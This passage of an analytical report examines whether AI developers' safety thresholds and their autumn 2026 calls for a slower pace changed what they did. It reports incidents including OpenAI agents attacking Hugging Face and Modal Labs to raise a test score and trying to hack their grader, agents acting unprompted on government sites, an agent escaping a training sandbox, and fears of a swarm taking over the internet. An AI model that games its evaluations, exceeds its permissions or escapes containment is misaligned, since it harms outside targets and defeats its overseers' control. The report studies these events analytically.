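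The other reading is that thresholds did change what companies did, and two comparisons support it. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day but gave the stronger protections only to Opus 4, the model it could not confirm was below the threshold. OpenAI's two latest coding models did about equally well on the hacking puzzles, and the newer one scored 90 percent on the web attacks, compared with 87 percent for its predecessor. The difference may have been larger on the simulated network. Even so, OpenAI abruptly changed who could use the model and how after a fairly gradual gain in ability, which is hard to explain without the threshold.

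These comparisons are weaker evidence than experiments would be, because the companies ran the tests and decided when to declare a result. OpenAI, for example, might have waited to call a model High until its vetting programme was ready. Still, a company that builds safeguards because it expects to reach a threshold is doing what supporters of thresholds hoped for. Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's departments worked together on the filters also suggests that thresholds prompted this kind of preparation, although he was describing his own employer.

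Thresholds probably led Anthropic and OpenAI to add safeguards sooner or more thoroughly than they otherwise would have, but there is much less reason to think they made any developer stop.

Even the first conclusion is uncertain, because nobody can observe what the companies would have done without their promises. They also had to think about new laws, customers, lawsuits and the scandal that would follow an attack. Anthropic held back its Mythos model without having promised to, so a company's restraint doesn't prove that a promise caused it.

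A rough calculation suggests that the kept promises are only weak evidence that promises matter. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that promises matter and that they don't. Suppose also that a developer reaching a threshold adds safeguards 90 percent of the time if promises matter, and 70 percent of the time, for other reasons, if they don't. Seeing safeguards in all three threshold cases would then raise the observer's confidence that promises matter from 50 percent to only 68 percent.

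A response that required a developer to give up more would be much more informative. Suppose a developer would stop at a threshold 30 percent of the time if promises matter and 3 percent of the time if they don't. A single stop would then raise confidence that promises matter from 50 to 91 percent. As of the end of August 2026, the closest example was OpenAI's decision that month to pause some internal work on Astra, which was followed by a further pause in September.

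## What happened when rival developers called for a slower pace in autumn 2026

Between September and early December 2026, the heads of competing AI developers repeatedly said that AI was advancing too fast, sometimes within hours of one another. This unplanned episode is the closest thing so far to a real-world test of whether rivals who call for restraint come to expect it from one another.

### The Hugging Face attack and the open letter

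The calls grew out of the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents attacked that company and another, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause its training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) later wrote that he was alarmed because the agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the grader scoring them.

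On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wanted the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) called it the most important open letter in years and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

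Axios reported that the employees who signed the letter acknowledged that no company could slow down alone, which suggests they were not counting on rivals to follow a good example. But the letter doesn't show whether the companies were in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, since employees could sensibly ask for the government's help in either.

OpenAI, meanwhile, slowed some of its own work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which it published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Of OpenAI's pauses in 2026, this one was most clearly connected to an announced threshold.

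刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. It had resumed part of this work by the time of the announcement, but its largest planned run was still on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. Altman said that new models would still arrive soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

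OpenAI was under commercial pressure. Its revenue rose 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's investors were disappointed. OpenAI had little wish to fall further behind, which makes its pause a more convincing sign of concern. However, some readers quoted by 刘 suspected that developers would start to blame safety whenever a training run went badly. Outsiders would have difficulty telling such an excuse from a real safety concern.

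### Nine hours on 12 September

The pressure increased again in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a dire warning about the threat AI posed to humanity. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), this happened just before the leaders' calls. By 11 September Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with his staff. He wanted to coordinate it with rival companies, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, warned that the companies might find it hard to agree.

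Amodei published his essay the next morning. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He feared that in six to twelve months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so he thought "even an extra year or two" might greatly reduce the danger.

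His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to act | Progress by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators check that a company follows its safety practices | Each company | METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four assessors |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | Six companies had signed an accord on safety controls, but had set no limit on progress |
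| Coordination with authoritarian states | Governments | The White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

For the third step, Amodei expected stricter terms to be harder to agree on. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, would be the easiest. Tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with its deterrent.

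The other leaders replied the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that developers needed to "pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay's direction was right but that the details needed working through.

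Altman had been thinking about a pause before the essay appeared, so his agreement doesn't show that Amodei persuaded him or that a focal point was forming in these nine hours. The leaders also agreed only on a direction. Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time to make models safe, rather than as a halt to training, and he named no level of ability at which anyone would stop. Schelling's enemies could recognise whether the other side was keeping to "no gas", but a developer that wanted to go "slower" along with its rivals would not know how much slower they meant.

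Late that night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing, "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His challenge was a fair test of whether the calls were sincere, because a company that wants rules only to burden its competitors has no reason to slow down first.

### The step that a rival copied

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, which it did two months later on narrower terms. This is the autumn's best example of one developer's announcement changing what another did. The step was specific and required fairly little of a company, and outsiders could see whether a company had taken it. Embedded evaluators make a later promise to slow down easier to check, but they don't slow a company down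 themselves.

The copying also doesn't show that OpenAI expected restraint from Anthropic. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described a different way good practices spread. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

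If he is right, companies copy one another to compete for staff, whatever they expect their rivals to do at a threshold. Copying works well for practices that make a company more attractive and require little sacrifice. It should work less well for a long delay, since a company that falls behind may become less attractive to the researchers it wants to hire.

### OpenAI stops training again

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Hours later the company said it had paused training of its latest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press).

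OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, so it went further than the conditional commitments discussed earlier would have required. But the condition for resuming was OpenAI's own confidence. Competitors could learn that the company would stop after an alarming incident, but not what would make it stop next time or for how long.

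Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later gave the company's account of the episode in their essay. They wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes them as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

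It is unclear how much OpenAI lost by pausing training, and its rivals had no way to tell. Two weeks before the pause, OpenAI had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it needed its computers for existing subscribers, who were using Astra heavily. Pausing training may have freed some machines for paying customers. OpenAI also had a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by 17 November, less than eight weeks after the pause began. The company may still have lost a good deal, because a pause in training can delay models that were due many months later.

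### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump had just ruled out a slowdown. He had agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

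1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. Companies should also make sure their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

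Mascellino's account of the accord includes no capability threshold, deadline or penalty. The accord is weaker here than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to set thresholds and to stop if no safeguards could keep the risk below them. It is more specific about who should check a company's work, and its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Those meetings could produce a common threshold, but the accord does not require one.

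Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it might be embarrassed, but a president who does not want to slow AI development is unlikely to punish a developer for going too fast. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

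The accord may therefore have strengthened the signatories' expectation that each of them would have outside evaluators and a board safety committee, but it gave them no reason to expect a competitor to delay a model.

### Two announcements on 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI both returned to the subject on the last day of November. In the essay setting out his principles for legislation, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developer intends. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Amodei presented the delay as a precaution, not as a response to a particular security incident.

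The delay came 20 days after Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. No if-then commitment in its policy required a delay, and Amodei gave unfinished safety work as the reason. So if the threshold played a part, it did so by making that work more urgent.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the two principles they proposed, the limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over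 its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

The second principle is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. They backed perplexity as a shared measure and said that the first threshold should depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. That is a sensible criterion, but two developers could easily disagree about whether a given model still met it.

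The first principle makes the missing number more important. Altman wrote on X that the limits could increase "as confidence in safety measures increases", so rivals would need to predict how confident OpenAI or some future authority would be. The British government could change the Bank of England's inflation target without unsettling investors because the bank already had a number to meet and a record of meeting it. Developers, by contrast, would have to earn trust in a limit while changing it.

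The commitment never to build uncontrollable superintelligence has a similar weakness. A developer that goes ahead will nearly always believe, or at least say, that it can keep control, so its rivals could not point to a clear breach until very late. Anthropic's six-week delay involved a smaller promise, but competitors can compare that promise with what the company does in January.

#### How much time a waiting period buys

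Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help build later ones, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for the industry. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waiting periods in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

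These delays are short because a company continues its research during the wait with its best earlier model, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. Their estimate depends on one model of how AI speeds up research, and a company could also find a flaw during the wait that leads to a longer delay. Even so, a rival that learned of Anthropic's 14-day wait would have little reason to think that the race had changed.

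Terry (2026) wrote the next day in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's wider proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### What developers released and raised

The companies that called for a slower pace kept releasing stronger models and raising money, as the table shows. The table also includes two Chinese developers that signed none of these documents.

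| Developer | Where it held back | Where it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | Released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November and continued to prepare its share sale |
| OpenAI | Paused training in September and put off its share sale | Offered GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November and sought at least $30 billion from investors |
| Moonshot | Removed material on cyberattacks from its model's training | Released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November |
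| Alibaba | No announced restraint | Launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November |

Progress had not slowed by mid-November, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months, but Claude Fable 5.2 arrived only two to three months after GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2.

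Release dates, however, reflect a change of pace only after a delay. Both companies had probably done much of the work on these models before 12 September, and Altman had warned that a pause would show up in later releases. Anthropic's unreleased November model, which outscored Fable 5.2, is stronger evidence, because it means the company was still advancing quickly more than six weeks after Amodei's first essay. He had never promised to stop training, but a competitor could reasonably have taken "we must slow the pace" to mean that a slowdown would come sooner.

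The companies were also planning for financial growth. Basu reports that on the day of the White House Accord, OpenAI was launching a personal assistant and other products that act more independently. It was also seeking its $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman did give something up by delaying OpenAI's share sale until, he said, the company could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI could still raise money privately in the meantime.

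#### Developers outside the group

Berkowitz observed in September that nobody in China had similarly changed their mind. That autumn Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the strongest model whose weights anyone could download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka's December comparison, placed the model about three months behind the best commercially available closed models.

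That figure matters because, under Amodei's plan, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. Otherwise, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the lead is about three months, American companies acting alone could gain only a small part of the year or two he wanted. A six-week delay at the frontier would use up half the lead if Moonshot kept going at full speed. The true lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models they have not released, and Amodei hopes export controls would lengthen it further.

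Moonshot did show some restraint. The Next Web's October article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that removing cyberattack material lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The company limited a dangerous ability without joining any accord, so developers outside the group are not necessarily indifferent to danger. But its previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one was still far more capable of hacking. Moonshot also can't take back weights that people have already downloaded.

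### Following, overtaking and what rivals expected

OpenAI's September pause best shows how a rival responds to restraint, because OpenAI stopped first and publicly. Anthropic released its record-setting model about six weeks later, so the pause did not lead it to hold back a release. Anthropic gained no lasting advantage, since OpenAI had drawn level by 17 November. Anthropic may have worked faster when it heard of the pause, or become more willing to delay its next model, but neither company has published anything that would settle this.

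Anthropic's delay came two months after OpenAI's. OpenAI's restraint may have made Anthropic's easier, but the timing fits at least as well with both companies reacting to the same run of incidents. Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own security and alignment work. By 5 December, other developers had known about Anthropic's delay for only five days, so more useful evidence will come in the winter, when they have had time to match or exploit it.

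The companies' requests for rules suggest that they did not trust one another to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI argued that shared rules were necessary so that cautious developers would not fall behind, which would be a concern only if it expected at least some rivals to keep going. Amodei wanted a law because a single defector could endanger everyone. People calling for legislation also stand to gain from its details, so these statements are poor measures of what they believed. They are still some evidence against anchored expectations, since a developer confident that its competitors would stop at a threshold would have less need of a law to make them stop.

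Investors' behaviour is also hard to interpret. The high valuations suggest they expected AI companies to keep growing fast, but a company can earn a lot from existing models while it trains new ones more slowly. Share prices for the two companies would not have helped much, because they would have reflected beliefs about sales, chips and interest rates as well as safety pauses.

Nobody has yet measured anchoring among AI developers directly. A researcher could do so with a short survey asking staff at each company how likely they think each rival is to delay a model that crossed a named threshold. Repeating the question after every announcement would have shown whether the calls of 12 September raised those estimates. Bernanke's test also needs bad news, which the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November would have provided. If employees of OpenAI and Google had come to expect restraint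 from Anthropic in September, and their estimates had barely moved when Anthropic set a new record in November, their expectations would have been anchored.
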